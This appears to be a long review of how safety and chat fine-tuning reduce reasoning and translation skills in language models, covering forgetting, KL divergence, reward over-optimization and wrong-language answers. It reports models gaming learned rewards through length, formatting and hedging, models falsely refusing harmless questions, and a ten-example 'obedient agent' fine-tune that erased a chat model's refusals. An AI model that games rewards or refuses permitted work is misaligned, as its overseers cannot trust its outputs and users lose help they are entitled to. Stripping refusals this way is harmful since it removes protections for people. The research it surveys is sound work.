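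Two papers from November 2026 found smaller losses. Sun and colleagues tested DeepSeek models fine-tuned on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples with careful reasoning. Average accuracy on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell by 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 4.0 at 7 billion and 4.7 at 14 billion, so the loss grew with model size. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on written refusals. After training with the widely used GRPO algorithm, a 3-billion-parameter model called VibeThinker solved 176 of 200 mathematics problems, down from 186, while its rate of unsafe responses barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%. This was a single training run, but like LIMO32B, the model lost accuracy without becoming noticeably safer.

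MATH500 appears in most of these studies, so it gives a rough common scale. The scores are percentages, before and after safety training.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | 1,000 short, fixed refusals | 91.6 | 48.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-32B | The same | 92.6 | 74.4 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | The same | 81.4 | 10.2 |
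| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | 1,000 reasoned refusals | 91.6 | 87.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek 8B | 40,000 reasoned answers, over half to harmless requests | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek 8B | The same requests, answered by GPT-3.5 | 86.6 | 70.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek 32B | 1,000 answers with short reasoning, 100 harmless questions | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek 32B | 1,000 refusals without reasoning, 100 harmless questions | 92.2 | 52.2 |
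| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek 14B | 1,000 STAR-1 examples | 94.0 | 88.6 |

### Why the results differ

Huang and colleagues presented their result as contradicting SafeChain's, but their setup differed in several ways, any of which could have affected the result. They used 1,000 examples instead of 40,000, dropped the harmless requests, ran five epochs instead of two, raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) fivefold, and mostly tested a model from outside the DeepSeek family.

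The amount of safety data does not explain the disagreement, because Jiang and colleagues used 40 times as much and lost far less accuracy. Within a single recipe, though, more safety data can reduce accuracy further. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Ten examples were enough to raise the share of safe answers from 38% to 89%, so most of a set of 1,000 near-identical refusals adds little safety and may still reduce accuracy.

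None of these studies compared safety training runs that differed only in the number of epochs. In the experiment with 100 to 600 examples, adding examples also added training steps, so either could have caused the decline. Training for many epochs is not always harmful. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues ran 15 epochs with a lower learning rate and trained only a small set of added weights. After this training on refusals that it had first reworded itself, s1.1-7B was safe and its accuracy had risen slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%. Bianchi and colleagues also trained only added weights, which may be one reason they saw no loss.

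Mixing general data into safety training probably helps preserve reasoning accuracy. *Tulu 3* and *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, the two studies that put safety examples into a much larger general mix, both found almost no loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues tested this directly in their reinforcement learning method. Without the general reasoning problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.6 points lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems.

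Harmless examples protect reasoning only if their answers contain reasoning. Jiang and colleagues made a second version of their SafeChain dataset, with the same requests but answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model that does not write out long reasoning. More than half of the requests were harmless, yet after training on this version, the 7-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. After training on the original answers, it was 39.6%.

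Whether safety answers include reasoning matters more than how long that reasoning is. Zhang and colleagues got similar accuracy from long reasoning, short reasoning and a checklist of eight kinds of harm. Accuracy collapsed only when the refusals had no reasoning, and only in two of the four models. In those two, the loss depended on the benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 40 points on MATH-500 but gained almost two on LiveCodeBench, while Alibaba's Qwen3-14B lost 38 points on LiveCodeBench and under two on MATH-500. Each model seems more likely to have learned to skip its reasoning on one type of problem than to have lost reasoning ability in general, which should have lowered both scores in both models. Counting the outputs with empty reasoning would test this.

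The reasoning in DirectRefusal is a short stock phrase with no analysis of the request. That could explain why its effects are closer to those of refusals without reasoning than to those of the short reasoning that Zhang and colleagues used.

### Similarity to the model's own writing

The remaining explanation, suggested by Huang and colleagues, is that safety data does less harm when it resembles the model's own outputs. Xie and colleagues tested this by having s1.1-7B reword the reasoning and refusals before training on them. With DirectRefusal, average accuracy after training was 48.7% instead of 18.5%, and the model was almost as safe as with the original data. In a separate test with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as they increased the share of reworded examples from none to all. The 29.0% is puzzling because 600 original examples had given 16.4% in the test of quantity.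 If the two conditions were the same, results vary a great deal between runs, but a 37-point gain is still hard to dismiss. *ThinkSafe* (2026) applies the same idea by having the model generate its own safety data.

STAR-1 provides some independent support. Training on it lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' tests, but lowered the score of the DeepSeek model of the same size by only four in Sun and colleagues'. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 answers, and *Beyond SFT* (2025) suggests that this is why they suit DeepSeek's own models. However, the two groups scored their models differently, so the similarity between the answers and DeepSeek's models does not explain all of the 13-point gap. *Beyond SFT* also found that models trained on SafeChain scored far below the original reasoning model, contrary to what Jiang and colleagues reported.

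Other results fit the similarity explanation less well. The short reasoning that Zhang and colleagues used was written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, yet it did not harm the two DeepSeek models built on Qwen, so text from a different model is not harmful in itself. Rewording also makes the text more varied as well as more familiar, because it replaces a stock phrase with 1,000 different pieces of reasoning. The gains from rewording were largest for the two most formulaic datasets: 30 points for DirectRefusal and 21 for R1-ACT, whose reasoning follows three set steps. STAR-1, whose reasoning is more varied, gained only three points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the reasoning less formulaic.

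Xie and colleagues also showed that accuracy falls as a model's outputs drift from those of the original model. But they measured the drift on answers to MATH-500 problems. If a model can no longer solve a problem it used to solve, its answer will differ from the original whatever the reason, so this correlation adds little evidence about the cause.

Some of the answers scored as wrong may be refusals. On harmless questions that only sound dangerous, the models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 relied heavily on stock lines such as "I should not answer this question". Xie and colleagues also cited these stock lines to explain why the trained models' answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with the original model's. If the models were refusing to do mathematics, part of the safety tax comes from false refusals. The published accuracy scores do not separate refusals from failed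 attempts, so the size of that part is unknown.

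## Why fine-tuning changes skills it does not train

A language model uses the same weights to translate French, solve equations and greet a user. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to fit new examples or earn more reward, which can make the model's French worse unless developers take steps to preserve it. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for such losses. The new training may overwrite what the model knew. It may change how the model responds to a prompt without removing the underlying knowledge. Or it may push the model towards answers that score well on a flawed reward. One training run can involve all three, but they differ in whether the lost skill is recoverable.

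### Overwriting old knowledge

Neural networks that learn one task and then another often lose the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a model with 2 million parameters. The model was trained on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1000, and each new task wiped out its accuracy on the earlier ones. When the training data for each new task also included problems of the earlier kinds, which the model had generated before that stage began, it forgot nothing. The model therefore had enough capacity for all four tasks, and had lost the earlier ones only because the new data did not include them.

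However, a model can run out of room to store what it learns. Marek and colleagues compared small models trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter with others trained on 17,000, and fine-tuned both on Spanish while penalizing changes to their earlier predictions. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one was close to its storage limit, and every gain in Spanish made its English worse. Among models that were equally good before fine-tuning, larger ones forgot less, which agrees with the findings of Bai and colleagues and Harmon and colleagues. But a shortage of room can hardly explain InstructGPT's losses, because 13,000 example prompts contain very little information for a model with 175 billion parameters.

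*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked how a model's abilities changed during preference training. The researchers first applied SFT on chat conversations to OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They then repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. As the reward rose, scores for French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

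In one study, blending a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning in the lower layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. This suggests that chatting and translating rely on some of the same low-level features, which fine-tuning had disturbed. It doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model had lost those features, since blending puts part of the old model back. BLEU and F1 also penalize longer answers, so format may account for some of the drop in benchmark scores after fine-tuning.

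Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing skills even when every training example is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves this for a simple classifier. If the training answers share a style, fitting that style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and make previously correct predictions wrong. The proof covers only single-token answers, but the effect may matter for chat training, which teaches style on a very large scale.

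### Knowledge that the prompt no longer reaches

A model that fails an old task may still have the knowledge the task requires. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this with invented people, each given details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They pretrained a model on 100,000 biographies, taught it to answer questions about the same people, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

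Zheng and colleagues then took copies of the model at different points, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The practice questions did not contain the tested answers, so a copy could answer correctly only if the model had kept the facts. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies from the end of training scored 96%. The model had therefore lost at most a few percent of the facts. Almost all of the collapse happened because it could no longer access facts it still had, which they call spurious forgetting.

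A similar reversal occurred in safety. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an older chat model from Meta, at first refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, it refused none. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then restored its refusal rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, because refusing is a simple habit that ten examples might teach from scratch.

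Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how a model can hide facts without erasing them. In their simplified network, each fact has a key $k$, which stands for the subject and the question, and an internal state $h$, from which the network reads the answer. Training on $n$ new facts moves the state of an old fact $a$ at the rate

$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\,(k_b^{\top}k_a)\,\delta_b$$

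where $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the error on new fact $b$, and $k_b^{\top}k_a$ measures how similar the two keys are. All keys have something in common, such as the wording of the question. If the new answers also resemble each other, this common part pushes every old state in the same direction. The model then favors the new kind of answer, but the differences between the old facts survive. The rest of each key is specific to one fact and moves each old state in its own direction. Those changes are small at first, but they accumulate and cause lasting loss.

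A transformer trained on invented biographies behaved as this account predicts. Its recall of old facts first collapsed, then partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared in training, and finally declined slowly. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from its outputs, only the slow decline remained.

Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment with real facts in OLMo 2 1B, a small open base model. Recall of the old facts recovered on its own when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when they were about real products, whose names give hints about their makers. In the product case, removing one direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction changed nothing. They did not test chat training, but chat answers have a lot in common, so SFT could well cause the same kind of shift.

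In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained four chat models further on plain documents. Performance fell most in instruction following, mathematics and coding, the skills that chat training had improved most. They concluded that further training makes a chat model more like its base model.

In one case, further fine-tuning reversed most of an alignment tax. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 56.5% on the BBH reasoning tasks as a base model and 47.4% as a chat model. Fine-tuning the chat model on invented news articles raised its score to 53.9%. News articles don't teach a model to solve reasoning puzzles, so the chat model probably still had most of the ability it seemed to have lost. The results for MMLU-Pro are less clear. Chat training had lowered that score from 47.4% to 34.7%. Fine-tuning the chat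 model on biomedical documents raised it to 37.5%, but fine-tuning on the news articles lowered it further, to 26.9%.

### How far the outputs move

If chat training mostly changes access and style, a chat model should still choose most of the same words as its base model. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this on 1,000 requests in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the answers, then measured how highly the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while words that carried knowledge usually stayed the same. The two models differed most at the start of an answer.

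This became well-known evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the method favors that hypothesis because, at each step, the base model is given everything the chat model has already written. After "Thank you for asking! The", for example, the base model only has to continue an answer the chat model has started.

Changing a few tokens can also have a large effect on accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The predictions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions in one version and 98% in another. Yet putting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions recovered the gain in accuracy, and putting a similarly small number of base tokens into the trained model's solutions erased it. SFT changed many more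 positions than reinforcement learning did. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found the same contrast and reports that many of the tokens SFT changed were related to formatting.

Researchers often summarize such changes with the KL divergence. For a chat model that gives probability $P(x)$ to each possible output $x$, and a base model that gives it $Q(x)$, the divergence of the chat model from the base is

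$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows when the chat model favors outputs that the base model considers unlikely. Suppose the base model opens a French translation with "Le" with probability 0.9 and with "Sure" with probability 0.1, while the chat model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Then

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1}\approx -0.30+1.66=1.36$$

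The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. The direction matters, since the divergence from the chat model to the base is about 1.15 nats. The chat model's French may be just as good as before, with everything after "Le" unchanged. But it now opens four out of five answers with "Sure" and would lose marks for that under strict scoring. A model whose grammar had deteriorated could have the same divergence, so the divergence measures how far the outputs have moved but not whether the model has lost any skill.

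### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning affect skills outside the training task. They used each method to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings. In their experiments, both methods could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but SFT substantially lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

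The KL divergence from the base model to the tuned one, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58% in the classifier. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the classifier on the set of correct labels closest to its own predictions, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

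One explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is that the model trains on its own answers. It samples answers and training makes the successful ones more likely, so the model stays near its starting point, whereas SFT can pull it towards text it would never have written. This fits the finding by Xie and colleagues that training on refusals damages a model's reasoning less when the model has first reworded them. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT.

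Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) dispute both the explanation and the predictor in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained small models to imitate larger ones, varying one factor at a time. Forgetting depended heavily on the learning rate and little on whether the small or the large model wrote the training text. Average scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate but fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times higher. *Safety Tax* and *SafeChain* used different learning rates, which may therefore explain part of their disagreement.

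Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the KL rule on two of their chat models. The eight correlations between divergence and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, and three were negative, though each was calculated from only a handful of training methods. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) uses a different measure of distance and describes two runs that moved almost equally far, yet one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. A large divergence is therefore a reason to check for losses, but not a reliable measure of them. Shenfeld and colleagues themselves write that they cannot explain why a larger divergence would disrupt old knowledge.

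### Over-optimizing the reward

InstructGPT's largest losses appeared after reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict the finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. A difference in rewards may explain this. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded only success on the task, whereas InstructGPT's reward came from a learned model of human preferences. Training can exploit errors in such a model, leading to over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls.

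Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimized a language model against those. The true reward, according to the large model, rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, it followed

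$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and beyond that point further training makes the answers worse. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results. Gao and colleagues also warned against using KL divergence to compare different training methods, because a small but well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal.

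Newer studies find the same rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with a reward based on grading checklists. The more trustworthy of two scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score that training targeted climbed to 72%. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the pattern also appears in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) names length, markdown formatting and emojis among the features that models exploit. Unneeded additions like these lower scores on translation and short-answer tasks.

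In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions, while its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The term "strategic abstention" in the paper's subtitle suggests that the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer and may not have forgotten any law.

Over-optimization in this strict sense does not fit InstructGPT well. Contractors strongly preferred its answers to GPT-3's, so the quality that the reward was meant to measure had improved. A narrower version is more plausible, in which the reward model was a good guide for ordinary requests but a poor one for translation and short factual answers.

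### Lasting and recoverable losses

If fine-tuning has overwritten a fact, the loss should last until the model learns that fact again, because neither a better prompt nor retraining on other facts can bring it back. If fine-tuning has only changed what the prompt triggers, the skill should be recoverable, often after a little training on related examples. If the cause is over-optimization, losses should grow as training continues, but they may or may not last. A habit of hedging should be reversible, but long training against a bad reward can also overwrite knowledge.

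In InstructGPT, adding solved examples to the prompt removed the loss that SFT had caused on DROP, as we would expect if SFT had made the skill harder to access without erasing it. The examples helped the PPO model's translations much less, but that doesn't prove the translation skill was overwritten, since Zheng and colleagues recovered hidden facts by retraining their model, not by prompting it. The question is also open for safety training, which may change a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, classes this idea as a hypothesis tied to particular models and experiments.

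## How fine-tuning changes the wording and language of translations

InstructGPT's lower BLEU score on French-to-English translation could mean that its new wording was wrong or only different. A model may also translate so literally that the result sounds foreign, or answer in the wrong language. The evidence on these changes comes from general chat training and fine-tuning on translations, and none of it isolates the effect of safety training.

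### Llama 2 before and after chat training

The broadest direct comparison uses Llama 2 7B, a base model from 2023, and its chat version. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, had both models translate between English and 101 other languages, with 100 sentences for each direction. They averaged the scores over 12 groups of languages. The chat version had a lower BLEU score in 21 of the 24 averages and a lower COMET score in 15. These are six of the averages, with the base score first and the chat score second:

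| Direction | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Romance languages into English | 41.10 → 37.84 | 88.10 → 87.80 |
| English into Romance languages | 27.81 → 25.50 | 82.05 → 79.67 |
| Slavic languages into English | 34.00 → 30.94 | 84.90 → 83.90 |
| English into Slavic languages | 20.24 → 16.14 | 76.30 → 69.75 |
| Turkic languages into English | 9.51 → 8.88 | 65.95 → 66.15 |
| English into Atlantic-Congo languages, such as Swahili | 2.45 → 3.09 | 34.17 → 38.13 |

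For Romance languages into English, BLEU fell by 3.3 points but COMET by only 0.3. COMET depends less on exact wording, so the chat version probably kept most of the meaning and phrased it differently. The loss from English into Slavic languages looks more serious, because COMET fell by 6.6 points. SEScore, another metric that uses a neural network, was lower for the chat version in all 12 groups for translation into English, so style alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

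Both models received the same prompts, but the format suited the base model better. Each prompt contained eight examples, each written as a source sentence, an equals sign and a translation. Zhu and colleagues do not mention using a chat template or cleaning the outputs, so a note after a translation would have counted against the chat model.

The chat version's few BLEU gains were in languages that Llama 2 has barely learned. In *Could We Have Had Better Multilingual LLMs If English Was Not the Central Language?*, Diandaru, Susanto and colleagues (2024) tested translation from English into 11 such languages, including Igbo, Welsh and Tamil, none of which Meta lists in Llama 2's training data. The table counts the languages in which the chat version had a higher or lower BLEU score than the base model.

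| Model size | Examples in the prompt | Chat version higher | Chat version lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 13 billion | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 13 billion | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The chat version's advantage disappears as the model gets larger and the prompt includes more examples. Chat training may have helped the small model understand the task, while the larger base model could work it out from five examples. But nearly all of these scores are below 10 BLEU, a level that Diandaru and colleagues treat as almost useless. Only Tagalog scored higher, and there the 13-billion-parameter chat version lost 2.6 points with five examples.

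In this study, the base model's prompt contained only pairs of sentences, whereas the chat version's prompt also included an instruction to translate and leave out explanations. The paper's description of its method does not mention trimming the outputs, so the base model could have lost points if it went on to write another sentence pair.

BLOOM and its instruction-tuned version, BLOOMZ, are a poor pair for this kind of test. BLOOMZ's fine-tuning data, xP3, includes sentences from the Flores benchmark, so Zhu and colleagues left BLOOMZ out of their main results. They also had experts translate 1,000 sentences from recent news into Chinese. BLOOMZ did much worse on the news than on Flores, while the other models did about equally well on both. mT0-XXL was also fine-tuned on xP3, so its large lead over BLOOM on Flores-101 in Bawden and Yvon's tests may come partly from test sentences in its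 training data.

Direct comparisons of newer base and chat models on translation are scarce, so it is unclear whether the Llama 2 result applies to current models.

### Answers in the wrong language

Llama 2's chat version may have lost points on Slavic languages partly because it answered in English. Zhu and colleagues do not report the language of the outputs, but *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in a larger version of the model. The paper tested models on general requests in 15 languages and counted the answers in which every line was in the right language. On six of the languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, the share of such answers was 98.5% for the base model of Llama 2 70B and 6.0% for the chat model. The share fell from 94.7% to 12.1% for Llama 3 70B, but rose from 85.9% to 99.6% for Command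 R, a multilingual model from Cohere.

Marchisio and colleagues, who work at Cohere, suspected that the Llama models had been trained on too much English chat data. To test this, they fine-tuned two copies of the base version of Command R. One was trained only on English data, first with SFT and then with preference training. For the other, 10% of the SFT data and half of the preference data were in other languages.

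Some requests were in the language the answer should be in. Others were in English and asked for an answer in another language, which is closer to a translation request, although the task was usually to write or explain something. The "lines" columns give the percentage of answers with every line in the right language. The "words" columns give the percentage of those answers that also had no stray foreign words.

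| Model | Lines, request in the answer's language | Lines, request in English | Words, request in the answer's language | Words, request in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2 | 1.1 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Base model, question-and-answer layout | 85.3 | 20.9 | 99.7 | 97.0 |
| Base model, one example | 94.1 | 90.7 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Base model, five examples | 99.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
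| English SFT | 77.8 | 78.3 | 96.2 | 91.7 |
| English SFT and preference training | 74.3 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 87.4 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 78.2 | 95.5 | 90.0 |
| Multilingual SFT and preference training | 98.9 | 89.4 | 93.4 | 86.9 |
| Command R as released | 98.6 | 68.1 | 96.3 | 94.0 |
| Command R as released, one example | 68.3 | 82.9 | 92.7 | 92.3 |

English SFT made the model worse at answering people in their own language, lowering the first score from 86.2% to 77.8%. Preference training on English data lowered it further. Multilingual SFT raised the score to 98.3%, even though 90% of its data was still English. The harm therefore came from leaving other languages out of the fine-tuning data, and including a small amount of them prevented it.

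When the request was in English, the language of the SFT data made almost no difference (78.3% and 78.2%). Marchisio and colleagues suggest that this test mainly requires a model to follow an English instruction such as "Reply in French". The base model almost always failed without examples but passed 95% of the time with five, even though none of the examples were in the requested language. It could already write in the right language and only needed examples to make the task clear. With five examples, the base model matched or beat every fine-tuned version in both "lines" columns.

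Adding an example to the prompt affected Command R very differently after chat training. When the request was in the answer's language, one example in another language cut the released model's score from 98.6% to 68.3%. This supports Xu and colleagues' warning that few-shot prompts can make chat models look worse than they are.

Preference training also made stray words in the wrong language more common, even when the training data was multilingual. Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 Chinese answers from Command R and found nine points where it had switched to English. The model was less certain about the next token at those points. The average entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over possible tokens, was 1.23, compared with 0.36 elsewhere. In one case, the English word "called" was only the third most likely choice but still had a 22% chance of being picked.

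The temperature setting controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, so it affects how often stray English words appear in its answers. At temperature 0, where Command R always picks the most likely token, 97.2% of its answers had no stray English words, compared with 86.5% at temperature 1. Two versions of a model can therefore differ in how often they mix languages just because an evaluator ran them at different temperatures.

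The 70B chat version of Meta's next release, Llama 3.1, answered in the right language 99.0% of the time across all 15 languages, up from 46.0% for Llama 3. It was less reliable when a request in English asked for an answer in another language, using the right language 81.4% of the time.

### Translations that are too literal

A translation can be accurate and in the right language but still sound unnatural. One model translated the German phrase "mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen" as "gain more quality of life", where an English writer would put "improve the quality of life". *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such wording is. Five models, including GPT-4, translated 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English, and three professional translators marked the unnatural passages. A translation counted as unnatural if these passages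 made up more than a fifth of it. On average, 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones were unnatural by this measure.

When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to polish its own translations, the share of unnatural documents fell from 43% to 25%. Asking for natural wording in the original request did not help, and in one comparison the share rose from 50% to 53%. GPT-4 could write more naturally than it did when asked to translate, much as the model in Zheng and colleagues' experiment still had facts that it no longer produced when asked.

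Li and colleagues suspected that models learn the literal style from the translations used in SFT, so they checked 500 sentence pairs from the training data of ALMA, a family of specialized translation models. By the same one-fifth standard, 40% of the English–Chinese pairs and 34% of the German–English pairs were unnatural.

They then fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on about 31,600 sentence pairs from the ALMA data. One version of the training set kept the original translations, another replaced them with translations by GPT-4, and a third used the originals as polished by GPT-4. The table shows the results for Llama. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower values suggest more natural wording. The ranks come from the professional translators, with 1 as the best.

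| Training translations | Perplexity, English to Chinese | Perplexity, German to English | Average rank, Chinese | Average rank, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 103.3 | 84.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New, by GPT-4 | 104.9 | 88.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Original, polished by GPT-4 | 90.0 | 72.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Polishing the training data gave the most natural translations on every measure. Training on GPT-4's own translations gave little or no improvement, so the benefit did not come simply from imitating a stronger model. Polishing did not reduce accuracy, and scores on a version of COMET that needs no reference translation rose from 80.0 to 81.8 for Chinese and from 80.5 to 81.0 for English. Perplexity fell and estimated quality rose in all four additional languages tested. For English to German, perplexity fell from 56.5 to 44.0.

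Li and colleagues also found that removing the least natural 20% of the training translations improved both naturalness and quality. Removing up to 40% made the output even more natural, but heavy filtering eventually harmed both.

These experiments show that unnatural training translations make a model's translations less natural. They didn't test whether chat or safety training has the same effect, because the models were retrained only to translate. Flawed translation data probably doesn't fully explain literal wording, since the ALMA models were trained on that data and still wrote more natural Chinese than the general chat models. ALMA-13B's translations were unnatural in 36% of documents, compared with 76% for Mistral 7B's chat version.

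Fine-tuning on translations can make some wording less literal. In *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on human translations and tested it on idioms. Its idiom translations became less literal or stayed about as literal as before. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, because Stap and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning, on a task where it had started out weak, while Li and colleagues compared different sets of training translations.

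### What tuning for translation costs

Developers fine-tune models on translations because it makes them better translators. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of Google's Gemma 3 models fine-tuned for translation. On English to German, the 27-billion-parameter model's score on MetricX, an automatic measure of errors, fell from 1.63 to 1.19 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model scored 1.36, which was also better than the original 27-billion-parameter model.

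The same kind of training can damage abilities that a standard translation score does not cover. Stap and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on up to 89,000 human translations. General translation quality improved, but three other abilities declined after only 18,000 examples:

- **Formality.** German has formal and informal words for "you". With five informal examples in the prompt, LLaMA 7B had used the informal forms 98% of the time. This fell to 86%.
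- **Context.** German and Russian use "he" and "she" for objects as well as people, so a translator into English may need earlier sentences to choose between "she" and "it". Falcon 40B's accuracy fell from 91% to 85%.
- **Technical text.** With five examples in the prompt, LLaMA 7B's COMET score for English-to-Russian texts about COVID-19 fell from 83.1 to 82.3. This is a small loss, but similar ones appeared in most of the other technical tests.

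More training data generally made these losses worse. LLaMA 7B kept more of its abilities when half of its training examples were ordinary news documents in a single language. Fine-tuning on translations alone lowered its accuracy on formal German by up to 20 percentage points, and the mixture reduced this drop to 2.5 points. The mixture also produced better translations overall. The average COMET score was 79.0 before fine-tuning, 81.5 after 178,000 translation pairs, and 81.8 after 89,000 pairs and 89,000 documents.

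Those were base models that learned the desired style from examples. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, tested whether chat models still follow plain instructions about a translation after fine-tuning on translation. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs, then asked it for formal or informal translations, masculine or feminine forms, and longer or shorter versions. When asked for a formal Spanish translation of a question about a favorite movie, the original model used the formal "usted", while the fine-tuned one used the informal "contigo".

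They also compared several ways to prevent such losses. One was a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's outputs. Another, elastic weight consolidation, adds this penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{0})^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight of the model, $\theta_i^{0}$ is its value before fine-tuning, and $F_i$ estimates how much that weight matters for other tasks. The penalty limits changes to important weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A third approach mixed other examples into the training data. In the table, "general average" covers eight benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and reading, and "translation instructions" is the average over formality, gender and length.

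| Fine-tuning | COMET | General average | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Translations only | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| With a KL penalty | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| With general chat data | 86.9 | 60.0 | 34.5 |
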